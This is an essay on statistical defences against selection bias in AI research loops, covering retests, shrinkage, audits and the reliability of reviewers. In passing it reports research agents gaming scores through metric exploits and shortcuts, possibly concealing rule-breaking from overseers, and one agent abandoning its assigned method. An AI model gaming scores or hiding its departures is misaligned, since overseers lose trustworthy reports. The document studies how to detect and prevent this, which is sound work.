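Reading the finished paper is a poor way to detect selection on test results. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge which projects had done this, in a sample where half had. Its accuracy was 53.5% from the paper alone and 70% when it could also read the logs and code. Even then, it missed a third of the biased projects and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If only ten projects in 100 were biased, it would catch about seven and raise about 24 false alarms. Keeping test scores out of the reward function would prevent this selection.

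### Fresh seeds and other untested safeguards

A more direct defence against lucky reruns is to ignore the score that won a candidate its place. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that does this. It first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure σ, the standard deviation of a single run. It then reruns the top few candidates with new seeds and accepts one only if

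average of the new runs − baseline average ≥ 2σ

and every new run also meets the safety constraints. This is a strict rule, because an average varies less than a single run. With four new runs, 2σ is four standard errors of their average. The cost is that a real improvement of exactly 2σ would pass only about half the time, and most smaller ones would fail.

Under this rule, a lucky rerun could get a candidate into the retest but could not help it pass. An agent could still enter many near-copies of one method, and one of them might get lucky twice. Neither Anthropic study describes such a retest within its search, so we don't yet know how agents like theirs would respond to one. A simpler change would be to have the leaderboard show the average score when an agent runs the same code more than once. Reruns would then make the score more accurate without raising it on average, though this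 too would miss near-copies.

Telling agents about the checks may also help, as it perhaps did in the second Quran study by Askarbekuly and colleagues. It is unclear what the agents knew in the study of ten failures. According to the main text, the briefing never mentioned the unseen benchmark, but an appendix lists a note about it among the briefing's contents. Running the same search with and without an explicit rule against picking the best rerun could settle whether disclosure works. The experiment would need to detect reruns without relying on the agents' reasoning, since agents that know the rule may be less open about breaking it.

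## Statistical corrections for a selected winner

Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds removes the luck it had in training, but removing its luck on the test set requires new items that played no part in the search. A score from fresh seeds and new items is unbiased because it wasn't used to choose the winner. When fresh data are scarce, researchers can instead adjust the winning score or widen its uncertainty interval. These corrections need little or no new data, but they rest on assumptions that a research loop can violate.

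### Retesting on fresh data

Before a retest, the researchers freeze the code of the winner and the baseline and fix the rule for accepting the winner. They then train both with new seeds and score them on the same fresh items. An item counts as +1 if only the winner gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The average is the gain, and the test needs this many items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D − g²) / g²

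Here g is the gain the test should be able to detect, and D is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is right. z₁ sets how often a useless change passes (1.645 for 5%), and z₂ sets how often a real gain of g passes (0.84 for 80%). To detect a gain of 1 point when the models disagree on 10% of items, the test needs about 6,200 items. At the same rate of disagreement, the spam company's final test set of 2,000 emails could reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 points or more.

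Halving the gain quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. A gain of 0.3 points would take about 69,000 items. Comparing similar models takes fewer items. If they disagreed on only 2% of items, 1,200 would be enough to detect a 1-point gain.

Testing several finalists takes fewer test items than one might expect. Splitting the 5% error budget evenly among ten finalists gives each 0.5% and raises z₁ to 2.58. The test then needs about 11,700 items, and all ten finalists can be tested on the same items.

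These figures treat the two trained models as fixed, so they leave out seed noise. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of 0.71 points from seeds alone. Detecting a 1-point gain requires a total standard error of about 0.40, so with one run of each version, no number of items would be enough. With eight runs of each, about 10,000 items would be enough.

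A retest is unbiased only if the researchers report every result. If they report only the changes that pass, they are selecting again. In the 6,200-item test, changes with a true gain of 1 point that pass show an average measured gain of 1.14 points. Changes with a true gain of half a point pass about a third of the time, and the ones that pass show an average measured gain of 0.93 points. A failed retest also uses up its items, so a revised candidate needs new ones.

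### Shrinking the winning score

Shrinkage needs no new items, because it uses the scores of all the losing candidates to judge how lucky the winner probably was. Suppose a loop has tried 100 changes. Their measured gains average −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.25, and repeated runs put the noise at 1 point. The winner shows a gain of 2.5 points. The correction has three steps:

1. Subtract the noise variance from the variance of the measured gains to estimate the variance of the true gains: 1.25² − 1² = 0.5625.
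2. Divide this by the variance of the measured gains to get the real share: 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36.
3. Keep that share of the winner's lead over the average: −0.5 + 0.36 × 3.0 = 0.58.

The best estimate of the true gain is therefore 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.8. The change has about a five in six chance of helping. Assuming an average gain of zero across candidates would have raised the estimate to 0.9, so the losing candidates' results affect the estimate even when nobody plans to use those candidates.

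Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction in their original paper. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes them as advising analysts to combine each estimate with a prior, a statement of what values were plausible beforehand, and only then choose. The version above is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the scores.

If all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. If some are noisier than others, it can change which one is chosen, as in the coin-box example from that essay's comments. The nine unreliable labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the known labelling error accounts for 66.5. Only the remaining 7% of the variance reflects real differences between boxes, so shrinkage keeps 7% of each label's distance from the mean. This reduces the label of 60 to 49.4, just below the exact label of 50. The correction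 therefore picks the right box, though 49.4 is still too high for the other box, which holds 45 coins.

Another of the essay's readers objected that the corrected values still depend on prior estimates and might hide old mistakes. This is a real weakness, because even 100 scores determine the prior only roughly. In the example, sampling error in the variance alone could put the winner's corrected gain anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.0. With ten scores, the estimated variance of the true gains would be negative nearly a quarter of the time.

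The shape of the prior can matter even more. Suppose 99 in 100 changes do nothing, one gains 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. A measured gain of 5 points is then almost certainly real, but a normal prior with the same mean and variance would shrink it to about 1.0, and a researcher might discard a valuable change. The same prior would shrink a measured gain of 2.5 points too little, to 0.54 instead of the correct 0.05.

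*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the statistician Bradley Efron, examines a correction that avoids choosing a shape for the prior:

corrected score = score + s² × slope of ln f at that score

Here f is the density of the measured scores, which an analyst can estimate by fitting a smooth curve to a histogram of the scores. Above the peak the curve falls, so its slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. If f is a normal curve, the formula gives the same 0.58 as before. In a research loop, the formula is weakest for the winners, because they lie at the far end of the histogram, where there are few scores to fit.

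In a long search, early changes have larger true effects than late ones, so estimating the prior from all of them leads to overestimates of late winners' effects. Using only recent changes reduces this bias but leaves fewer scores for estimating the prior.

### Corrections in online experiments

Internet companies have faced a similar problem for years. They test a new feature on a random group of users, launch it if it does significantly better than the old version, and then add up the measured gains of everything they launched. This sum overstates the total gain. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing such experiments, describes work on this bias by Lee and Shen (2018), who worked at Airbnb and also proposed corrected estimates.

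The expected overstatement is a sum over every test, including those that failed:

total overstatement = sum of s × φ((threshold − true gain) / s)

Suppose a company tests 100 features that have no effect, measures each with a standard error of 1, and launches those with a measured gain above 1.645. On average, it launches about five and reports a total gain of about 10.3, which is entirely due to noise. The formula depends on the true gains, which are unknown. Using the measured gains instead gives an average correction of about 14.3, which is too large by about 4.

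In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner's curse”*, Andrew Gelman recommends replacing Airbnb's correction with a multilevel model, which uses all the experiments to estimate the prior and the individual effects together. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives a proof for the simplest version. If the noise and the true effects are normal and the company's prior is correct, the shrunken total for the features that passed the threshold is right on average, and its 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. The correction then needs no adjustment for the launch rule.

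A regression can estimate how much of a measured gain is real without assuming a normal prior. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) used both regression and empirical Bayes in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, and found that their methods reduced bias and improved the coverage of confidence intervals. One way to set up the regression is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and fit a line that predicts the gain in the second half from the gain in the first. The slope estimates the share of a measured gain that is real.

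A research loop could do the same by splitting its test items, but it should also train a separate model for each half. If it scores the same trained model on both halves, a lucky seed raises both scores, and the regression's estimate of the real effect includes that luck.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

An ordinary 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for data-dependent choices, explains that this interval loses its 95% coverage guarantee when the candidate is selected using the same data. If ten candidates are equally good and have independent noise, the winner's interval contains its population score 78% of the time, and with 100 candidates this falls to 8%.

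The simplest remedy is a simultaneous interval, which is wide enough to hold for all candidates at once and so must hold for the winner. With 100 candidates, it extends 3.5 standard errors each way. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) develops an alternative that needs only a bound on how large the errors are likely to be, so it works for candidates that share test items. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a related method that corrects only for a subset of likely winners. If ten of the 100 had a plausible chance of winning, the interval would shrink to about 2.8 standard errors.

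A conditional interval contains the true gains that would make the observed score unsurprising, given that the candidate won. Suppose the winner's measured gain is 2.5 points, the runner-up's is 2.3, and the noise is 1 point. The winner had to score above 2.3 and only just did. When a candidate with a poor true gain wins, it usually wins by a small margin, so this narrow win is weak evidence of quality.

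| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Simultaneous, 100 candidates | 2.5 | −1.0 to 6.0 |
| Conditional on winning | −0.8 | −16 to 4.0 |
| Shrinkage | 0.58 | −0.6 to 1.8 |

The conditional interval is too long to be useful here because of the near tie. If the runner-up had gained only 0.5, the interval would run from 0.1 to 4.5, almost the same as the ordinary one. This fits Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation, where the expected disappointment is only 0.07 when the values of three options lie three noise standard deviations apart.

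Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method limits the length of the confidence interval. According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, it uses the conditional interval when the signal is strong and a simultaneous one otherwise. It loses the conditional guarantee, so the interval contains the true value 95% of the time over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each particular one.

Adding randomness to the choice can also shorten the intervals. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose among candidates at random, with probabilities that strongly favour high scores. When candidates nearly tie, any of them can win, so the choice uses up less of the information in the winner's score. They report shorter intervals than existing methods and winners nearly as good as those from taking the top scores.

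*Valuing Winners* (2026) presents an interval that needs less computation than resampling methods. It is intended for organisations that need an accurate figure to justify using a winner.

All these intervals suit a fixed shortlist better than a whole search. The conditional calculation requires knowing which scores would have led to the same winner. In a loop, different scores would also have led a language model to propose different candidates, and nobody can write down how the proposals depend on the scores. Shrinkage gives the shortest interval in the table only because it assumes a prior, so a wrong prior makes the interval wrong.

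### Evaluating a choice rule with SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, change the question from how good this winner is to how good a procedure for choosing winners is. Their method, SIREN, starts after a search for better prompts has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates and set aside fresh test items.
2. Split the items randomly in half. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
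3. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with ten splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the test items, which avoids running the search again.

Each candidate's weight is the probability that a user would deploy it. Weights that change gradually with the scores also keep the mathematics valid, because a tiny change in a score cannot suddenly switch the choice from one candidate to another.

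Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used eleven models and four search budgets, and searched with either random search or DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically. Each row of the table shows the average error over 44 cases, in percentage points against a common reference.

| Subject and search method | Highest score | SIREN |
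|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

Most of the difference in the table comes from how the reference is defined, rather than from a large winner's curse that SIREN removes. The reference is the performance of SIREN's own weighted choice, and its weights are nearly equal. A candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the others 30%, the best gets a weight of only 10.9%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the top candidate should beat it even without luck.

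Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with what its own choice rule would achieve on fresh data. By this measure, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both correctly indicated whether the tuned prompts beat the default in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's curse was small here, probably because each shortlist had only six to ten candidates and the evaluation used over 1,100 items.

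The rule for choosing a candidate can change the conclusion about whether tuning helped. For Yi-1.5 on maths, with DSPy and the smallest budget, the default prompt and the top candidate both scored 19.6%. SIREN's estimate for its weighted choice was 16.2%. Someone who planned to deploy the top candidate would wrongly conclude from that estimate that tuning had lowered the score by 3.4 points.

The correction is more useful when many candidates are equally good. In a simulation with 50 such candidates and 500 items, the highest score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 49.3% of the time. Intervals based on SIREN did so about 95% of the time.

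SIREN's guarantee covers the frozen shortlist and the weighting rule, but not the search that produced the shortlist. Evaluating the search too requires rerunning it on different data. Zhang and colleagues did this for one model and one small search budget, with 20 complete reruns. That may be practical for a short prompt search, but it would multiply the compute needed for a week-long research loop by 20.

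### False discoveries in a stream of tests

A loop that tests hundreds of changes needs to control how many of its accepted changes are false positives. A test at the 5% level passes 5% of useless changes, but the share of false positives among accepted changes also depends on how many of the tested changes are real improvements. People often mistake the first percentage for the second. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) warn in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that even some vendors of testing tools promote misleading ideas about the statistics.

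Suppose 3% of changes are real and the rest do nothing. Out of 1,000 changes, a 5% test with 80% power gives these results:

| | Real changes | Useless changes | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 30 | 970 | |
| Pass the first test | 24 | 48.5 | 67% |
| Pass a second, fresh test | 19.2 | 2.4 | 11% |

After one test, two out of three accepted changes are false. A second test on fresh data cuts this to about one in nine, at the price of losing another five real changes. It costs little, because only about 7% of changes reach it. A single test strict enough to let through the same number of useless changes would need more than twice as many items for every candidate, though it would keep 24 of the real ones. (If most failed ideas do harm instead of nothing, fewer of them will pass and the false share will be lower.)

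For a batch of finalists, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of accepted changes that are false, here to 10%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 10% × rank / number of finalists, and accepts everything up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest p-values among ten finalists are 0.002, 0.009, 0.021 and 0.032, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure accepts four changes. Dividing a 5% error budget equally among the finalists would accept only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts more changes but gives a weaker guarantee, since it allows some of them to be false.

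A loop can't rank results it doesn't have yet. Online versions therefore set the level of each test, meaning the chance that a useless change passes, before seeing its result. Many of them keep this ratio below a target such as 10%:

sum of the levels of all tests so far / number of changes accepted so far

One correction limits the sum of the significance levels of all tests so far, divided by the number of accepted changes (counted as 1 until the first acceptance). Under some technical conditions, keeping this ratio below a target also keeps the expected share of false acceptances below that target. A loop that ran 1,000 tests at the 5% level and accepted 72 changes would have a ratio of 69%. At the 0.25% level, it would accept about 26 and have a ratio of about 9%, provided each test had enough data to keep 80% power.

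The rule becomes very strict when the loop runs out of good ideas. Each test adds to the numerator, but the denominator grows only with new acceptances, so the evidence required to accept an idea keeps rising. The guarantee also requires valid p-values, and p-values computed on a search set the loop has already adapted to are not valid.

Checking a test repeatedly before it ends causes a separate error. If a researcher looks at an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, a change with no effect passes about 19% of the time.

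Some tests remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. One works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary capital. Whenever the old and new models disagree on an item, the capital grows by 10% if the new model is right and shrinks by 10% if the old one is. If the new model is no better, the expected capital never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The researcher can therefore check after every item and accept the change as soon as the capital reaches 20 units.

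With a true gain of 1 point and 10% disagreement, this takes about 6,000 items on average, close to the 6,200 of the fixed test. A gain of 2 points takes only about 2,000. However, some tests take much longer than average. A researcher who stopped at 6,200 items would detect the 1-point gain about two thirds of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test. The bets also compare only the two trained models, so repeated training runs are still needed to account for seed noise.

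### Showing that nothing got worse

Researchers often check for side effects by testing whether other abilities dropped significantly, as Chen and colleagues' capability gate did. Finding no significant drop is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 2 points on a 200-question benchmark, and the old and new models disagree on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.2 points, so a significance test at the 5% level would miss the drop 77% of the time. It would miss the drop even more often on a smaller benchmark, so a poor evaluation makes a change easier to approve.

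A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the change. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. They accept the change only if

measured difference − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

With a margin of 2 points, a change that truly lowers the score by 2 points passes only 5% of the time, however small the test is. If the change has no effect, the test needs about 1,500 items for the change to pass 80% of the time. If the change lowers the score by 1 point, its true effect is only 1 point inside the margin, and the test needs about 6,200 items for the same pass rate.

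When a change must pass a test on each of several abilities, the 5% significance level needs no correction, because a harmful change has to pass every test. But harmless changes fail more often. With three independent tests at 80% power each, only 51% of harmless changes pass all three. Raising that share to 80% takes about 2,400 items per ability.

Zhang and colleagues' reruns show how much data such a test can need. They tested whether SIREN's weighted choice in one fixed run performed within 1 point of the prompts that repeated searches returned. The measured difference was −0.47 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.98 to 1.89, so they concluded that they had not established equivalence. Because an interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a narrow enough interval would take about six times as much data even if the measured difference were zero.

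Performance can also decline gradually over a loop. If the test allows each new version to be up to 2 points worse than the previous one, ten accepted changes could lower the score by 20 points. With 1,500 items, a change that lowers the score by 1 point passes about a third of the time. Comparing every version with the original baseline limits the total loss. These tests also need fresh items, because a search that uses their results can find candidates that pass by luck.

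### The supply of fresh data

A loop that tests 100 changes a night on 6,200 fresh items each uses 620,000 items a night. Running the first test on the search set saves most of these items. In the base-rate example, about 72 of 1,000 changes pass that test and need fresh data. Testing these separately would take about 450,000 items, while testing them in batches of ten, at 11,700 items a batch, would take about 85,000. Adaptive reuse may let more than 5% of useless changes through the first test, in which case the fresh tests will need more items.

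Batching works only if the loop gets no results until the whole batch has finished, because earlier results could let it adapt later candidates to the confirmation set. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout and Blum and Hardt's Ladder allow more reuse of that set by limiting the information the loop gets from it, but they don't reduce the number of items needed to detect a small gain.

How hard it is to get new items depends on the task. Fresh text for measuring bits per byte is plentiful, but labelled examples take human work, and some data arrive only with time. If the spam company labels 1,000 new emails a week, it can test for a 1-point gain about every six weeks. Testing for a 0.3-point gain would take about 16 months, and spammers would have changed their habits by then.

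Training runs are the scarce resource in autoresearch. *AutoScientists* reports seed noise of about 0.0007 bits per byte. Confirming a gain half that size would take about 50 runs of each version, or 100 five-minute runs in total. Those runs would occupy one graphics processor for a whole night, in which the loop could have tried 100 new changes. The baseline's 50 runs can be reused for several comparisons, but if they happen to score badly, every change compared with them will look better than it is.

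## What a metric can decide without human judgment

With enough fresh data and computing time, a loop could run most of these retests without a person. It could then select which changes to adopt, if someone had chosen the tests and thresholds in advance.

### An acceptance rule

Suppose a loop searches freely on its search set, but adopts a change as its new baseline only after six steps:

| Step | What the loop does | Gap it narrows |
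|---|---|---|
| Known noise | Trains the baseline with several seeds before the search and sets the required margin from their spread | Measured score and population score |
| Isolated scoring | Scores candidates in a separate program, with code and labels the agent cannot reach | Mostly the same gap, but it also stops the agent from altering the metric |
| Fresh confirmation | Freezes the candidate, retrains it with new seeds and scores it on unused items | Measured score and population score |
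| Varied unseen benchmarks | Tests the candidate on several benchmarks that differ in kind from the search metric | Population score and target |
| Larger scale | Repeats the comparison with a bigger model or a longer run | Population score and target |
| No loss elsewhere | Runs non-inferiority tests on a list of other abilities | Population score and target |

The last three steps narrow the gap to the target only in the directions that the researchers thought to test.

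Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, give a precise form for the confirmation step:

lower confidence bound on (candidate's score − baseline's score) ≥ smallest useful gain

If the smallest useful gain is 1 point and a retest measures a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.18 points, so the change passes. A measured gain of 1.5 points would fail, although it is clearly above zero. Researchers register the baseline, budget, stopping rule and statistical test before the run. Every audit that starts uses part of a fixed error budget, even if it never finishes, so abandoning a disappointing audit and starting another uses more of that budget.

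The full rule would reject many good changes. If a real improvement has an 80% chance of passing each of the last four steps, and the results are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. A stricter filter also doesn't necessarily lead to better results. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports that stronger verification did not produce better discoveries in a preregistered test in two domains. An analysis outside the registered plan suggested that the mix of proposers supplying the ideas mattered instead, which makes sense because a filter can only choose among the candidates it receives.

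### A trial in economics

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) built several of these safeguards around autoresearch. Economists have long worried about colleagues who try many statistical models and report the best one, and coding agents make this much easier. Shin's protocol keeps autoresearch's written instructions, fixed evaluator and single editable script, along with a log of every attempt. After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on a holdout.

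Shin tested the protocol on forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent had to improve a method called peLASSO, which drops some of 23 professional forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended. The table gives each method's typical forecast error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasters, so lower is better.

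| | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

On the holdout, Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their lead over the simple average. Run 3 had looked better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. These results are tentative because the holdout covers only 36 quarters. The one-sided p-values for the two successful runs are 0.18 and 0.13, and Shin treats them as descriptive. The language model may also have learned about 2017 to 2025 in training, so Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof.

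The instructions asked for a way to tune peLASSO and ruled out combining it with other methods, although they also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and failed on the holdout. Run 2 switched to a different method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected their recent bias. Shin credits the bias correction with most of Run 2's holdout gain. Someone who wanted better forecasts would call Run 2 a success, but it did not show how to tune peLASSO. The log shows this change of method, but the score of 0.811 does not.

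### Why scores cannot certify the metric

Run 2 illustrates a general limit. Two worlds could give every candidate the same scores on every test the loop runs, even though the gains carry over to the target in only one of them. A rule that uses only those scores makes the same decisions in both worlds, so its decisions must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't help, because those would match too. To find out which world they are in, researchers need information from outside the metric, such as measurements of the target for some candidates.

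The argument is sound, but it still allows a lot of automation, because the metric is sometimes the goal itself. If a company wants a program to run faster and give exactly the same outputs, a timer and an equality check cover nearly everything it cares about. Once a person has confirmed that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, a proof checker can accept a proof of it without further human help.

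Tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models also provide outside information, without a person having to judge each candidate. Their usefulness depends on how well someone chose the benchmarks and models. In Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiment, the unseen benchmark resembled the one used in the search, so it did not reveal the failure on two others. If the loop also starts selecting on the unseen benchmarks, they become part of the metric, and the researchers need new outside information.

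Results from real use are another source of evidence. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who argues that "the era of evals is done" and that lasting improvement in deployed work is now the meaningful test. Such results are usually closer to the target than a benchmark, but they arrive late and can also mislead. If a company judged its spam filter by complaints, a filter that silently deleted genuine emails might look excellent, because people rarely complain about messages they never knew existed.

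The elaborate protocol of Ning and colleagues tests whether a gain in the registered score is real and whether the search's own experiments were needed to achieve it. Both tests take that score as the definition of a useful result. For the second test, they give fresh agents the starting information but none of the run's later measurements, and the claim that the experiments were needed fails if any of these agents reaches the same score. In two tasks with real data, none of 96 did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scored product was a table of 16 values, ten of them real measurements, and the fresh agents had only two of the ten.

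### Auditing a random sample

People can supply the missing information without checking every change. Auditors review a random sample of the accepted changes, and the agent doesn't learn which ones are in it. For each sampled change, the auditors read the code and the log, rerun experiments where necessary, and decide whether the change serves the target. They should decide before seeing the score, since a high one may sway them.

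If n audits find no failures, the same exact formula that Ning and colleagues use for their 96 agents gives an upper limit on the failure rate. With 95% confidence, it is

failure rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no audit finds a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5% after 30 audits, 3% after 100 and just under 1% after 300. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

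Karpathy's two-day run kept about 20 changes, so collecting 300 accepted changes would take 15 such runs, or about a month. The changes within a run are also related, because each builds on the last and an exploit accepted early may stay. If exploits affect whole runs, the number of clean runs matters more than the number of clean changes. Fifteen clean runs show only that fewer than about 18% of future runs would contain an exploit.

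The limit applies to changes like those in the sample, so it no longer holds when the search finds a new kind of candidate. If auditors check a random 10% of accepted changes and the agent discovers a new exploit, the loop would have to accept 29 changes that use it before the auditors had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Random audits therefore suit failures that are easy to undo, but are a poor defence against a single disastrous failure.

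Researchers can reduce the delay by also auditing every unusual jump in the score. They should leave these audits out of the random sample's failure count, because jumps are more likely than other changes to be exploits. They should restart the count when they replace the language model, change the task or let the agent edit new parts of the code.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits put the limit at 2% instead of 1%. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of exploit, clean audits provide no evidence about it.

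Planting known flaws among the audited changes helps estimate what share of flaws the auditors catch. If they find 45 of 50, they probably catch at least 80% of flaws of that kind, which puts the limit at about 1.2%. The combined confidence is then at least 90%, because two separate 95% statements both have to hold. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did something similar in *ResearchGym* with an automated inspector that checks research agents' logs and code changes for signs of gamed scores. They planted known cheats and refined the inspector's instructions until it detected them better. A fair estimate of its detection rate needs different planted cheats, since the inspector can overfit to the ones used to refine it.

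Auditors may also lose the ability to judge the work as agents do more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to record how much human and automated review each defect had received. These records would show which real failures reviewers missed. The paper goes further, proposing that continued development depend on evidence that the responsible staff understand what they are building. It argues that existing measures of automation do not cover this understanding.

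### Combining many scores with few verdicts

When audits do find failures, 300 verdicts give only a rough failure rate. Prediction-powered inference makes the estimate more precise by adding a cheap automatic verdict on every change. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Then

estimated failure rate = automatic failure rate on all changes + average of (human verdict − automatic verdict) on the audited changes

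The second term corrects the automatic judge's bias. If the audited changes are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is inaccurate.

Suppose a company's loops have accepted 10,000 changes. A language model judges all of them and flags 7% as failures. People audit 300. Both the people and the model flag 18 of these, only the people flag another nine, and only the model flags another six. The human verdicts alone give a failure rate of 9%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The correction is (9 − 6) / 300, or 1 point, so the combined estimate is 8%, plus or minus 2.6 points. The people would have needed about 470 audits to be that precise on their own. (These margins rely on a normal approximation. If the audits find few failures or none, the exact formula is safer.)

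The more closely automatic verdicts follow human ones, the fewer human audits are needed. If the correlation between them is r and analysts weight the automatic verdicts optimally, the number of audits needed falls to about 1 − r² of the original. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number by about 81%, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only about 9%.

The loop's own metric is a bad choice for the automatic verdict because accepted changes have all scored well on it. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign example, the correlation between score and target disappears among candidates that survive strict selection. A benchmark the loop has never used, or a judge that reads the code, would probably save more human work.

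### How reliable human reviewers are

Human verdicts are noisy too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

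Together, those figures imply that each committee accepted roughly 25% of papers. Two committees that each accepted a random 25% would have disagreed on 37.5% of all papers, so expert review reduced disagreement by only about a third compared with chance.

The experiments measured consistency, and two committees could agree perfectly while both missing an inflated result. Reviewers are also poorly placed to notice selection, because most of the evidence is in the experiments a paper leaves out, and NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line of the paper itself. The logs and code helped the language model in Luo and colleagues' test, and they would very likely help people too. A complete log like the one in Shin's protocol may therefore improve an audit as much as a more expert auditor would.

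An acceptance rule can be useful without matching a perfect reviewer. A well-designed retest is probably a more reliable way to check whether a half-point gain is real than having an expert read the paper. Human judgment is more valuable where no one has yet written down what to test.

### Choosing the question and designing the test

The acceptance rule and the audits deal with results a loop has already produced. Researchers also choose which question to study, decide what evidence would settle it, and recognise when an approach has failed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that independent checks are most limited for judging what is worth studying and whether a result is real.

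Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, so people will increasingly work on the metrics, data and models on which agents can make progress without overfitting. Handing well-specified problems to agents would free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. The high scores of Wen and colleagues' agents support the claim that agents can search for solutions. But the agents also found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted, which suggests that designing evaluations will be hard.

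Kirgis and colleagues call the evidence on open-ended research "thin" because most studies give agents a fixed metric to improve. In mid-2026 they instead gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented graphics processors. The papers' original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

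The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they settled on an approach too early. One had planned to explore for 42 hours and committed to an approach after five. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after small, underpowered tests, which left them with the weakest ones. A rule could fix part of this by preventing a loop from abandoning an idea before testing it with adequate power. If each test has only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, tests of three correct hypotheses will all miss the effect 51% of the time. It is harder to see what rule could have detected that the agents' hand-picked examples were too narrow to answer the question.

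Automated reviews didn't make either paper good. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but it listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also consulted outside review tools and gave too much weight to one that recommended accepting early drafts. Relying on the most favourable of several reviews is another form of the winner's curse. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

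Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. The study is still compatible with Wen and colleagues' view. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-specified objectives. The more of it that is steady improvement on such objectives, the more an acceptance rule could decide.

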